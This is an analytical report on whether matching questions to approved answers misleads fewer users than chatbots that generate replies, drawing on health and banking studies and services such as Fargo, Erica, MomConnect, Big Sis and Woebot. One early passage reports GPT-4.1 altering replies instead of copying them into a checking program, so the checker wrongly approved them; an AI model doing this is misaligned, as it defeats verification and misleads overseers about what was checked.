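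The check takes 5–15 seconds on average. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it returns findings but doesn't block anything, so the customer's own software must decide whether to send the reply.

### Where a logical check can fail

A solver checks only the statements that a model has translated. AWS warns that a "valid" verdict doesn't cover claims outside the policy's variables. Suppose a chatbot gives the right withdrawal fee but invents an exemption for partner banks' ATMs. If the rules have no variable for partner banks, the solver could validate the fee without checking the exemption. A cautious operator could withhold any reply that the system can't fully translate.

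The translation can also be wrong without changing the solver's verdict. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) collected 950 translations of problems into logic. In 260 of them, the meaning differed from a reference translation but the solver gave the same verdict. A model that reversed "more than" and "less than" could produce such an error. The researchers trained another model to compare each translation with the original problem, and it told good translations from bad ones with an AUC of 0.96. A vote among five translations scored 0.86, so agreement is useful evidence, but translations that agree can still share a mistake.

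A model can alter a reply while passing it to the checker. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a system that checks whether replies follow instructions. The system wrongly approved 23 replies because GPT-4.1 had altered them instead of copying them into the checking program. Using ordinary software to copy the text would avoid this.

A reply can mislead people even if it has been translated perfectly into formal logic. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue that people draw conclusions that don't follow by formal logic. If a debit card withdrawal always costs £2.50, then "If you withdraw cash at a weekend, you'll pay £2.50" follows logically, but many customers would conclude that weekdays are free. The researchers suggest having a language model list what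 readers are likely to infer, then checking those inferences too. They haven't tested this, and the model might list the wrong inferences.

### Errors that matching avoids

Let g be the share of questions for which the model drafts a false statement, and m the share of those drafts that the check passes. Users then receive a false statement for g × m of their questions, which is 1% if both are 10%. A better check lowers m, but no checker in these tests caught every error. With answer matching, g is zero because the model drafts nothing.

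Matching can still accept answers that don't fit the question. When 80% of candidate answers fit, RAL2M's reported results imply that 2.8% of questions get a wrong answer. To lower that to the 1% above, a judge could accept at most 5% of the candidates that don't fit. A service that drafts and checks its replies could therefore mislead fewer people than a matching service with a weak judge.

Errors are easier to correct in a matching service than in one that drafts replies, because editing an approved answer corrects it for every later customer who receives it. A drafting model may word the same mistake differently each time, so correcting one reply doesn't prevent the mistake in later ones.

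## Measured effect on false answers in healthcare and finance

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study comparing answer matching with generated replies in a working health or financial service. The closest health studies tested chatbots that wrote their replies from curated sources. Wells Fargo and Bank of America don't let a language model write their assistants' replies to customers, but they publish only usage figures for those assistants, not error rates.

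### Cancer questions in Japan

Japan's National Cancer Center runs the Cancer Information Service, a website that medical professionals write and review. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, tested whether a chatbot would make fewer false statements if it had to answer from that site's pages. They built six chatbots, running GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each with the curated pages, with Google's top ten results, and with no reference material. All six wrote their own replies instead of matching questions to approved answers.

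Each chatbot answered the same 62 questions once, in Japanese. The website covered 31 of them, and the other 31 came from common concerns on Yahoo! Answers that it didn't address. Each chatbot had instructions to say so if it didn't know the answer.

One question was which hospital in a district of Sapporo would be best for a friend with bile duct cancer. With the curated pages, GPT-4 replied that the text had no information about hospitals there. GPT-3.5 did the same but also suggested a cancer support centre. Without a source, both models listed hospitals, including one that doesn't exist.

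The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained an invented name, a factual error or an unsupported claim that could cause medical harm. This definition covers more than text the model made up. For example, both Google chatbots named turkey tail as the most effective mushroom against cancer, a claim they may have copied from a website.

| Source and model | Covered questions answered (of 31) | Other questions answered (of 31) | Replies with a hallucination | Share of all 62 questions | Share of answers given |
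|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated pages, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Curated pages, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 0 | 2 | 3% | 7% |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 | 16 | 8 | 13% | 27% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 | 22 | 14 | 23% | 28% |
| No source, GPT-4 | 31 | 31 | 23 | 37% | 37% |
| No source, GPT-3.5 | 31 | 31 | 25 | 40% | 40% |

The paper's summary gives lower hallucination rates for the Google chatbots, 6% with GPT-4 and 10% with GPT-3.5. Those figures cover only the 31 questions that the curated website could answer, and they count declined questions in the denominator. More than one in four of the answers that each Google chatbot actually gave contained a hallucination.

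GPT-4's perfect score with the curated pages is based on 22 answers. If its true error rate were r, the chance of seeing no errors in 22 answers would be (1 − r)²², which falls to 5% when r is about 13%. At the usual one-sided 95% limit, the result can't rule out a true rate of up to about 13%. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 answers without an error.

### Most of the gain came from declining

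Much of the curated chatbots' advantage over Google's came from the questions they declined to answer. The two Google chatbots produced 22 hallucinations, 17 of them on questions the curated website didn't cover. The curated chatbots declined all of those questions.

On the covered questions, the curated chatbots gave 2 bad answers out of 52 and the Google chatbots gave 5 out of 42. If the sources were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Nishisako and colleagues report that the odds of a hallucination were 9.4 times as high with Google. On the covered questions alone, the odds ratio is (5/37) / (2/50), or about 3.4.

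GPT-4 declined 9 of the 31 questions that the curated pages could answer, while GPT-3.5 declined only one. Both chatbots used the same database, so failed searches probably don't explain most of the difference, and GPT-4 may have been more cautious. GPT-4 declined eight more questions than GPT-3.5 and gave two fewer bad answers, so the extra refusals were worthwhile if a bad answer is more than four times as bad as no answer.

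RAL2M's reported results allow a rough estimate of how a matching service would have done on the same 62 questions. If half of them had a fitting candidate, RAL2M's judge would have sent about 17 right answers and 4 wrong ones, which is worse than either curated chatbot. The comparison is unfair to matching, because Hong and colleagues tested their judge on deliberate near misses, whereas a question about hospitals in Sapporo is easy to tell apart from a page on treatments. Still, a model that writes only from approved pages, and declines when they don't help, can do better than a matching service with a weak judge.

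The study's summary describes two clinicians independently reviewing every reply, but according to the methods section, one researcher reviewed them and consulted a physician about unclear cases. Both models are also several generations old, so the 40% rate without a source is weak evidence of what a patient would get from a chatbot today.

### When the search returns the wrong passages

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* that giving a model passages from a broad medical library can make its replies slightly worse. They tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question twice, once from memory and once with 16 passages from sources such as research abstracts, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines and textbooks.

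Eighteen medical experts checked each stage of the process. They judged the passages and replies against a list of "must-have" statements, the facts a correct answer needs.

| Stage | Expert annotations | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the search find useful passages? | 30,800 | 22% of passages were relevant, and together they supported 33% of the must-have statements |
| Did the model use the right ones? | 26,032 | 41–43% of the passages it cited were relevant, and it cited 27–49% of the relevant ones |
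| Were the statements in the reply true? | 15,970 | Accuracy fell by up to 6% with the passages |
| Did the reply include what it needed to? | 7,700 | Completeness fell by up to 5% or so with the passages |

About 28% of the passages the search found for patients' questions were relevant, compared with 15% for the exam questions. Llama's replies were over 8% less accurate when it cited irrelevant passages than when it cited relevant ones.

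The study is less precise than its total of 80,502 annotations suggests, because more than two-thirds of them concern the passages and all of them come from the same 200 questions. The experts also agreed only moderately on whether a statement was true, with a score of 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison is more reliable than that score suggests, because each expert judged all four replies to a question. Still, a drop of a few per cent is weak evidence that passages do harm, though it is better evidence that they don't automatically help.

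The Japanese chatbots probably did better because their source suited the task. Half of their questions came from the curated website itself, and they could decline the rest. Kim and colleagues took their questions from existing collections, and their searches of a much larger library often found nothing useful. A clinic may therefore gain much less from giving a model many trustworthy documents than from giving it documents that cover its patients' common questions well.

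Filtering out irrelevant passages before the model read them and rewriting each question to suit the search recovered some of the loss. Together, these two simple changes raised Llama's scores by 12% and 8.2% on two difficult sets of medical exam questions, and GPT-4o's by 3.4% and 6.6%.

The filter does nearly the same job as the judge in a matching service, since both reject results that the search shouldn't have returned. But if the judge misses one, the patient receives an entire answer that doesn't fit, whereas a miss by the filter may add only one false sentence to an otherwise correct reply.

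### Clinical systems from 2026

Two newer systems drew on small curated sources but used a language model to write their replies. Both studies were too small to establish a low error rate.

Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York maintains a database on herbs and supplements, some of which interact with cancer drugs. In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, Hou, Gubili and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that draws on 26 of the database's 317 entries. They asked it five common questions about each herb or supplement, such as whether it interacts with drugs, and put the same questions to nine general models without access to the database. Three reviewers rated the replies without knowing which model had written them.

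| | Curated chatbot | Best general model on this measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 of 26 (92%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| Complete | 22 of 26 (85%) | 23 of 26 (88%) |
| Nothing irrelevant | 26 of 26 (100%) | 17 of 26 (65%) |

The percentages are based on entries in the database, although reviewers rated 130 replies from each model. So 92% isn't necessarily the share of replies that were correct. With 2 failures in 26 entries, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%.

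The gap between the chatbot and the nine general models would probably be smaller now, because the newest of those nine date from 2024. Some of the ratings are also odd. GPT-3.5 Turbo tied for first place among the general models on both correctness and completeness, while the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave complete answers for at most one of the 26 entries. Something other than medical knowledge, such as reply length, may have affected the scores.

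A system for heart failure patients in Canada comes closer to matching. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, instructed GPT-3.5 to answer only with sentences from a patient education website. Before any search, the same model sorted each question into one of three groups:

- **Answerable** questions, such as which tests doctors use to diagnose heart failure, get quotations from the website.
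- **Helpful deferral** questions, such as which lifestyle changes to make, get quotations after a warning to seek professional advice.
- **Nonanswerable** questions, such as which drugs to take, get a fixed refusal.

The model refused all 26 nonanswerable questions, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 11%. It also refused 12 of the 83 answerable questions, or 14%. It misclassified another two questions as not needing the warning, so it would have left the warning out.

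This test probably overstates how accurately the model sorts questions. GPT-3.5 generated the questions from the website and also suggested the correct group for each one. Two of the researchers reviewed those labels, but the test may still partly measure how consistent the model is with its own earlier output. Patients' questions are also less tidy than generated ones.

Zhang, Phan and colleagues scored replies by how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer, and didn't measure how many false statements reached the user. A dangerous change, such as a missing "not", would barely affect the overlap score. They also told the model to quote exactly but didn't use software to enforce it.

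An approved source doesn't by itself make errors rare. The Mayo Clinic assistant that Collaco and colleagues studied also wrote from approved material, and physicians considered 28% of its replies wrong.

### Fargo: a model that only reads the request

Wells Fargo's assistant, Fargo, shows how a bank can use a large language model without letting it write to customers. It helps people pay bills, transfer money and look up transactions. According to VentureBeat, which interviewed the bank's chief information officer, Chintan Mehta, a request goes through these steps:

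1. If the customer speaks, a speech-to-text model on the customer's device or the bank's side turns the words into text.
2. The bank's own software, including a small language model, finds personal details and replaces them with stand-ins.
3. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the cleaned text and returns the customer's intent and the relevant details, such as "savings account".
4. The bank's systems restore the personal details, do any calculations and carry out the request.

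Mehta said that none of the bank's interfaces to its own systems pass through the language model. This protects customers' data and has the main benefit of answer matching, which is that the model can't invent a balance or a fee.

Fargo can still make the equivalent of a false acceptance. If the model misclassifies a request to check a credit card as one about a savings account, the bank's systems will return a correct figure for the wrong account. Fargo also moves money, so an error could do more harm than a misleading answer.

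A confirmation step can catch such mistakes. American Banker describes how Bank of America's Erica uses one. If a customer asks to send Jorge $20 for lunch, Erica finds Jorge in the contact list, fills in a payment and shows the details for the customer to approve. This works because customers know whom they want to pay and how much. A customer who asks about a withdrawal fee can't check the answer in the same way, because they don't already know the fee.

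VentureBeat reports that Fargo handled 245.4 million interactions in 2024, up from 21.3 million in 2023. Wells Fargo (2026) announced in March that the total since the 2023 launch had passed one billion. These figures show that people use Fargo but don't measure how often it misunderstands them. A customer who has to rephrase a request three times may add three interactions to the total.

Even the usage figures are hard to reconcile. VentureBeat reported that Spanish accounted for over 80% of usage since September 2023, which would have been well over 200 million interactions by the time of the report. But Wells Fargo later put the total for Spanish-speaking customers at just over 160 million, or about 16% of all interactions. The bank hasn't published an error rate for either language.

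### What Bank of America's figures count

Bank of America's head of digital told Banking Dive that all responses from Erica, the bank's assistant, go through rigorous review so that it isn't "ad-libbing". That describes how the bank prevents invented text, but it doesn't show how often customers get the wrong response.

Bank of America's best-known figure is that more than 98% of users find the information they need, but its announcement, *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025), gives no method for it. The announcement doesn't explain whether the bank asked users or inferred success when they didn't call afterwards, or whether it counted people who succeeded once and failed several times.

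Forrester's *A Peek At Bank Of America's AI Playbook* also gives a figure of 98% for Erica, but calls it the "containment rate", which normally means the share of inquiries that end without reaching a member of staff. If the bank measured that, the 98% includes customers who gave up and those who believed a wrong answer, so a false acceptance would count as a success unless the customer called.

Erica's usage figures also include many interactions that aren't questions. When the total passed three billion in August 2025, Bank of America reported that clients had received and interacted with more than 1.7 billion "proactive" insights, such as a warning about a falling balance. If the bank counts these as interactions, they would make up over half of the total. That fits with American Banker's report that customers start about 60% of the time from Erica's home page, which shows insights and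 notifications, rather than by typing a question. Bank of America reported that the total had reached 3.8 billion by October 2026, with 24.2 million clients using Erica.

The system behind these figures has also changed. Fortune's *Inside Bank of America's build once AI strategy* (2026) reports that the bank built an updated version of Erica's architecture in 2025 for newer AI models. The bank's customer help page describes a pre-defined set of answers and no generative AI, so the newer models seem to be for other uses.

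In most of those uses, an employee stands between the model and the customer. Bacudo (2026), in *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls*, reports that more than 18,000 customer service staff use a tool that summarises why someone is calling and suggests what to do next. The bank says the tool has shortened calls by nearly a minute on average, which again measures speed, not accuracy.

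Another team has tested using generative AI to write stored answers. Staff at Merrill, the bank's wealth management business, search a library of about 10,000 answers. American Banker reports that the team had a model draft short answers to replace a six-page document on handling a dead client's account, and a person approved each draft.

RAL2M's Chinese experiment is still the closest thing to a controlled test in finance. It didn't include a chatbot that writes its own replies, so it can't show whether matching misleads fewer bank customers than a well-built RAG system would.

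### How often models depart from a supplied document

The advantage of matching depends on how often current models add false statements when they have the right document, because matching prevents those statements. The main tests of this use general documents, so they apply only indirectly to a clinic or a bank.

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has models summarise documents and uses another model to detect claims that the documents don't support. In August 2025, the best models had hallucination rates below 1%, including 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.8% for o3-mini-high. So many models did well that Vectara switched to a harder set of documents, designed to reflect complex business uses.

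Rates on the new set are much higher. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a secondary source that reproduces Vectara's results, gives 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as of March 2026. Rates rose tenfold in seven months because the documents changed, not because the models got worse, so a single "hallucination rate" means little unless you know what the model had to read. The rate may be closer to 1% for a bank's simple page of card fees and closer to 10% for a long insurance policy full of exceptions.

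Automatic detectors also make mistakes, which matter most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 1% of summaries contain an unsupported claim, and the detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would report a hallucination rate of about 1.8% (0.8% + 0.99%), and more than half of the flagged summaries would contain no unsupported claims. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes an attempt to improve on such detectors by showing a judge model examples of hallucinations that people had marked.

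Google's test of the same ability gives lower scores. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), models had to answer a request using only a supplied document:

| Model | Answering from a supplied document | Factual recall without a document | Using web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% | 75.3% |

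According to Google DeepMind (2024), which launched the test, an accurate reply still fails if it doesn't properly address the request. A score of 69% therefore does not mean that 31% of the replies contained a hallucination. Three judge models first check whether the reply is a real attempt at an answer, so a model that refused everything would score zero. They then check whether the document supports the reply.

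The most useful result for a bank or a clinic is that Gemini 3 Pro was 5.2 percentage points worse than its predecessor at answering from a document, even though it was far better at recalling facts and using search. The drop is larger than the margins of error can explain, so a service can't assume that a newer, more knowledgeable model will stick more closely to its approved text. One possible reason for the drop is that a model with more knowledge has more to add to what the document says.

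The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and may do better. In Zhang and Chen's recent test of quotations from clinical guidelines, even the best models had full support for only about 93% of their claims after a second search for evidence.

### How much matching still gains

Summarisation tests give the model the right document, but a real search sometimes returns the wrong one. The tests don't measure this error, which affects both RAG and matching. If a customer asks about a credit card fee and the search finds only the debit card page, a RAG system may write a fluent, faithful summary of the wrong fee.

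Let s be the share of answers that use the wrong page or stored pair, and h the share of the other answers in which the model adds something false. The share of wrong answers is then

- RAG: s + (1 − s)h
- Answer matching: s

If the search and the judge select the wrong source 3% of the time (s), matching is wrong 3% of the time. RAG is wrong 3.97% of the time if writing the reply adds errors at a rate (h) of 1%, and 12.7% of the time if h is 10%. Improving the search and the judge could therefore matter more than preventing the model from writing when the documents are simple, but most of RAG's errors would come from the writing when they are complicated.

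The value of s will differ between the two designs, though. A RAG system reads several passages and can use the right one even if the search ranks it third, while a matching service usually judges only the top candidate. A written reply may also mention that the fee is for debit cards, so the customer can notice the mismatch. But a matching judge only checks for a mismatch, and Joren and colleagues' results suggest that this focus helps.

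The earlier formula for the share of sent answers that are wrong can be used to work out how good the judge must be. Suppose 80% of candidates fit and the judge accepts 56% of those, as in RAL2M. To match a RAG system that is wrong 10% of the time, the judge could accept up to 25% of the candidates that don't fit. To match one that is wrong 1% of the time, it could accept only 2.3%. RAL2M's best method accepted 13.9%, which would be low enough to match the first system but not the second.

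A bank or hospital could compare the two designs for its own service by running both on the same real questions and having staff mark the answers without knowing which design produced them. If one design was wrong 4% of the time and the other 2%, it would need about 1,100 answers from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than the 22 answers behind the best result in the Japanese study, but a large bank receives 1,100 questions within minutes.

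## What users lose and gain: coverage and satisfaction

A service that sends only approved answers can disappoint people even when it never misleads them. It has nothing to send when staff didn't foresee a question, and an answer written for everyone can't reflect one person's circumstances. No trial appears to have compared user satisfaction with matched answers and generated replies. The closest evidence comes from two experiments that compared a generative chatbot with one that used fixed content. A health chatbot in South Africa did somewhat better when it generated its answers, while there was little difference between the two versions of a mental health app.

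### How much a fixed set of answers can cover

A small set of answers can cover most questions, but the remaining questions vary widely. MomConnect is a free messaging service that South Africa's health department offers to pregnant women and new mothers, and its helpdesk staff reply largely with template answers. In *Towards Automating Healthcare Question Answering in a Noisy Multilingual Low-Resource Setting*, Daniel, Brink and colleagues (2019) analysed about 230,000 of the helpdesk's questions and replies. After they merged near-duplicates, 126 answers covered close to 70% of the data. Many of the other answers occurred only once or twice. A system limited to those 126 answers would leave about 30% of questions unanswered, and most additional answers would each help very few people.

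Chatbots that write replies from approved documents also leave questions unanswered. *ASHABot* (2024) describes one for community health workers in India. It replied "I don't know" to 75 of the 374 questions testers asked (20%), and nine of its other 299 replies were inaccurate. The Japanese cancer chatbot that made no false statements left 40 of its 62 questions unanswered.

Some approved answers fit the question only roughly. Big Sis, a South African chatbot on sexual and mental health run by the charity Girl Effect, used to respond to typed questions with a list of approved articles and quizzes. In an example from Girl Effect's *Building with GenAI* (2025), a user writes that she is bleeding but isn't on her period. Four of the five items Big Sis offers are about ordinary or missed periods, and the fifth is "Unexpected bleeding after sex", which may not be her situation.

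Follow-up questions are also difficult. Software can't find the right answer to "What if that doesn't work?" unless it combines the question with the earlier messages. When Girl Effect asked users for feedback on generated answers, most sent a follow-up question instead. But people don't always want an open conversation. In supervised sessions with 12 women and girls aged 13 to 24, few asked several follow-up questions without prompting from the chatbot. All 12 liked typing freely, but they thought it would work better with more guidance and some menus.

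### MomConnect lets the mother choose

MomConnect's helpdesk could not keep up with the questions it received. Daniel and colleagues put the median wait for a reply at 20 hours. A few years later, Verma (2022), in *Using AI to improve maternal health chatbots in South Africa*, described a team of three receiving more than 1,200 messages a day at peak times. IDinsight, a research and data organisation, built a matching service called Ask A Question to take over the common ones. It works like this:

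1. Staff write "content cards", each with an answer to a common question. Health professionals check the cards and the government approves them.
2. A mother types a question in her own words, and the software returns the five closest cards unaltered.
3. She decides which card, if any, answers her question.
4. If none does, she can send the question to the helpdesk.
5. The software also looks for signs of an emergency and passes urgent messages to staff.

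Showing five cards makes up for a weak search. In Daniel and colleagues' test, the best model ranked the right answer first 62% of the time and in the top five 90%. The test covered only questions that one of the 126 common answers could settle. If those made up 70% of all questions, the right answer would have appeared in the top five for about 63% of all questions.

When a mother chooses from a list, she picks the matching card instead of the model. She knows what she meant better than a model does, but she may not know which card is medically right. For example, a woman who types "pain in my belly" may not know whether she needs the card on heartburn or the one on signs of labour.

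IDinsight's *Behind Ask A Question* reports that the first version cut the helpdesk's workload by 60%, but doesn't explain how this was measured. In the same article, IDinsight hopes that a better version could instantly answer "perhaps 90% rather than 60% of people", so the 60% may be the share of questions that never reached staff. That share would include questions from mothers who gave up or accepted the wrong card. Bank of America's containment rate has the same problem. Still, for a mother who would otherwise have waited 20 hours, an instant list containing the right card is a large improvement.

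The service had handled over 880,000 questions by 2025, according to *The Power of Dialogue*, an account by Reach Digital Health, which runs MomConnect with the government. A conference abstract, *AI Powered Personalisation at Scale*, gives a figure of over 600,000 by May of that year. ITU's *MomConnect*, a project page from the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that in 2026 the programme had more than 280,000 active users a month and still had a helpdesk run by people. It also reports that 96% of mothers in the programme attended antenatal care, compared with 76% nationally. The 96% figure is for the whole programme, including its reminders, so it doesn't show what the matching service contributed.

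### The claim of 100% accuracy

*Why "Ask A Question"?* (Ravinutala, 2024), from the service's developers, describes it as "a hundred percent accurate", with no hallucinations and no misleading responses, because it sends the cards exactly as staff wrote them. The service does not invent text, but the claim overlooks false acceptances, and the measured results show that the right card is often missing.

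| Source | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel and colleagues, research model | The answer that staff had sent came first | 62% |
| Daniel and colleagues, research model | The answer that staff had sent was in the top five | 90% |
| Verma, Ask A Question in 2022 | The right card was in the top five | About 65% |
| Reach Digital Health, Ask A Question by 2025 | "FAQ matching", with no definition | 83% |

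These tests used different content and methods, so they don't show a steady trend. The operator had required only 50% before launching the 2022 version, whose list lacked the right card about a third of the time. Not all of those failures misled mothers, because a mother could see that no card fitted and ask the helpdesk. Settling the matter would require knowing how often mothers act on the wrong card, and neither organisation appears to have published that figure.

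The accuracy of the emergency detector is even harder to interpret. Reach Digital Health reports 85% accuracy, and says that about 100,000 urgent queries had needed staff by May 2025. Depending on which total is right, that is 11–17% of all questions, so a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 83–89% of questions. The 85% may come from a test sample with a higher share of emergencies. Either way, operators need to know what share of urgent messages the detector misses.

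As with Tessa, the guarantee against invented text lasts only while the operator leaves the system unchanged. Ravinutala explains that an operator can have a language model write a summary for each user by changing a single parameter.

### Generated answers against a list of articles

Girl Effect tested what users gain from generated answers in a four-week experiment, part of a pilot that ran from 9 December 2024 to 13 January 2025. When someone typed a question, one version of Big Sis checked that it was on topic and then had GPT-4o write an answer from the charity's approved content. The other offered the usual list of articles. About 4,000 people used the generative version.

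| | Generated answer | List of articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the answer | 86.2% | 80.3% | 5.9 points |
| Found Big Sis supportive | 78.3% | 71.8% | 6.5 points |
| Would definitely recommend it | 53.4% | 48.0% | 5.4 points |
| Came back | 59.5% | 53.2% | 6.3 points |
| Opened information about health services | 38.8% | 34.5% | 4.4 points |

These are the charity's own figures. On its website, Girl Effect presents the last three as relative increases: "11% more likely to recommend", "12% more likely to return" and "13% more likely to access information about health services". These percentages are correct, but they make gaps of four to six points sound larger.

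Users of the generative version also asked about three times as many questions (203% more). People may ask more because the answers are useful, or because the first answer left something out. The follow-up questions they sent as feedback suggest that both happened. Someone who got a list could also keep reading without typing another question.

The groups may not have been fully comparable. *Building with GenAI* describes some of the results as a comparison between people who received a generated answer and people who didn't. People whose questions failed the topic check received no generated answer, so if Girl Effect counted them in the second group, part of the difference could come from who was in each group.

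The test also doesn't show whether the generated answers were medically correct. The charity's automated checks rated 99% of answers safe and 100% relevant according to its report, or 100% safe and 97% relevant according to its website. The charity also claims on its website that users who got generated answers were 17% more likely to know key information about depression, but according to the report, there were too few quiz responses to compare what people had learned.

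Matching can engage users more than ordinary menus do, without a model writing anything to them. Girl Effect reports that Big Sis users consumed 40% more content when AI suggested articles to them. Users of the charity's Indian chatbot sent twice as many messages when OpenAI's models suggested existing content to them.

### Woebot's trial found little difference

Woebot is a mental health app that guides people through cognitive behavioural therapy exercises, such as questioning a negative thought. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 adults to use one of two versions for two weeks. The rules-based version sent prewritten text. The generative version used OpenAI models from the GPT-3 generation to write parts of the conversation, with checks on the models' inputs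 and outputs.

| | Generative version (81 people) | Rules-based version (79 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the app after 3 days, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond with the app after 2 weeks | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Users' problems described accurately | 98% | 69% |
| Days active | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |
| Serious or app-related adverse events | 0 | 0 |

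The bond score is part of a standard measure of "working alliance", the relationship between a patient and a therapist. The trial used the accuracy figures to measure empathic listening, and took them from users' replies when Woebot summarised their problem and asked whether it had understood.

Most people couldn't tell which version they had. About two-thirds of each group thought they were using generative AI, so 66% of the generative group guessed correctly, but only 34% of the rules-based group did.

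The rules-based version misunderstood almost a third of the problems people described, yet its users were just as satisfied. Woebot Health, the company behind the app, suggests that asking "Am I hearing you correctly?" may come across as empathetic. A matching service could similarly ask "Is this about using a debit card abroad?" before sending an answer, which would also catch some false acceptances.

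Reviewers checked 2,207 generated responses and found none that broke the safety rules, for example by giving medical advice or a diagnosis. But staff would not have approved all of them. When someone wrote only that they were "hungover", the app replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

Woebot Health paid for the trial and employed the researchers. The trial had too few participants to test for differences between the versions. If nearly everyone completed the satisfaction questionnaire, the true gap could be anywhere from 2.4 points in favour of the rules-based version to 1.4 points in favour of the generative one. A large benefit from generated text is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

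### Why the two tests differ

Part of the explanation may be that people used Woebot and Big Sis for different purposes. Woebot leads the conversation, and its exercises depend mainly on what users write about their own thoughts, so prewritten prompts suit it well. Big Sis users arrived with questions and had to search a list of articles for the answers. A bank's customers are more like Big Sis users in this respect.

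Sample size could also explain why a benefit showed up in only one of the two services. A trial would need nearly 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the gap in return rates that Girl Effect found. Woebot's trial had about 80 in each, so it could reliably detect only a gap of about 22 percentage points or more, and could have missed a benefit as modest as Girl Effect's.

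The tests also measured different things. Woebot's questionnaire covered two weeks of using the whole app, while Big Sis asked users about its answers a few hours after they had sent a question. Better answers would affect the second measure more directly.

Neither comparison included a service that picks one approved answer and sends it. Such a service might have satisfied Big Sis users more than a list of five articles when it picked the right answer, and less when it picked the wrong one. Girl Effect's result is therefore better evidence against lists than against approved answers.

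### How people react to "I don't know"

People dislike refusals more than false answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The replies mixed true answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. Participants found the false answers more satisfying than refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

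An explanation helped only when refusals were rare. Some participants saw a bare refusal, while others also read that the AI had found too little information or conflicting information. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with refusals was as follows:

| | Bare refusal | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 18 questions refused | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 of 18 questions refused | 1.24 | 1.41 |

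The increase in the second row could be due to chance. Even the higher rate, 22%, is low for a strict matching service. With RAL2M's reported results and approved answers that fit 80% of questions, such a service would decline more than half of the questions.

Refusing to answer some questions didn't earn the system extra trust, as participants rated its other answers no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. The refusals didn't lower the system's average overall rating either. They lowered it only among people who strongly disliked uncertainty, who were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. The users most put off by a cautious service may therefore be among the easiest to mislead elsewhere.

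These participants judged answers to someone else's questions and had nothing at stake. A patient asking about a medicine might value a refusal more, or find it more upsetting. But the results are still a reason not to use satisfaction scores to decide when a service should decline to answer. Lowering the threshold replaces some refusals with false acceptances, which could raise satisfaction while misleading more people.

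A partial answer may be better than a flat refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people evaluate different ways of responding to potentially harmful requests. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by over half compared with a flat refusal. People may react differently when a service lacks an answer, but a bank could still try this with approved text. If it has no answer about using a particular card abroad, it could say so and then send its general guide to using cards abroad. It must include that admission, or the customer may take the guide as an answer about that card.

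### Bank customers who get stuck

A poor fallback can be worse than a refusal. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, describes bank customers who wasted time, felt stuck, received inaccurate information or paid more in fees, especially when they couldn't get help with their particular problem. The bureau's director at the time, Rohit Chopra, told reporters that it had repeatedly found complaints of "customers getting stuck in circular arguments with a robot", according to PBS's *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog*. Older people and those whose main language isn't English could find it particularly hard to reach a person.

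Kiplinger's *AI ChatBots Create Risks, Frustration for Bank Customers, Report Says* links these loops to chatbots that send preset replies or direct people to FAQ pages. Complaints don't show how common the problem is, but matching could cause it. A customer who rephrases a question may get the same unhelpful answer because the search finds the same stored pair and the judge accepts it again. Software can detect a repeated answer and offer to transfer the customer to a person.

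### Where people go after a refusal

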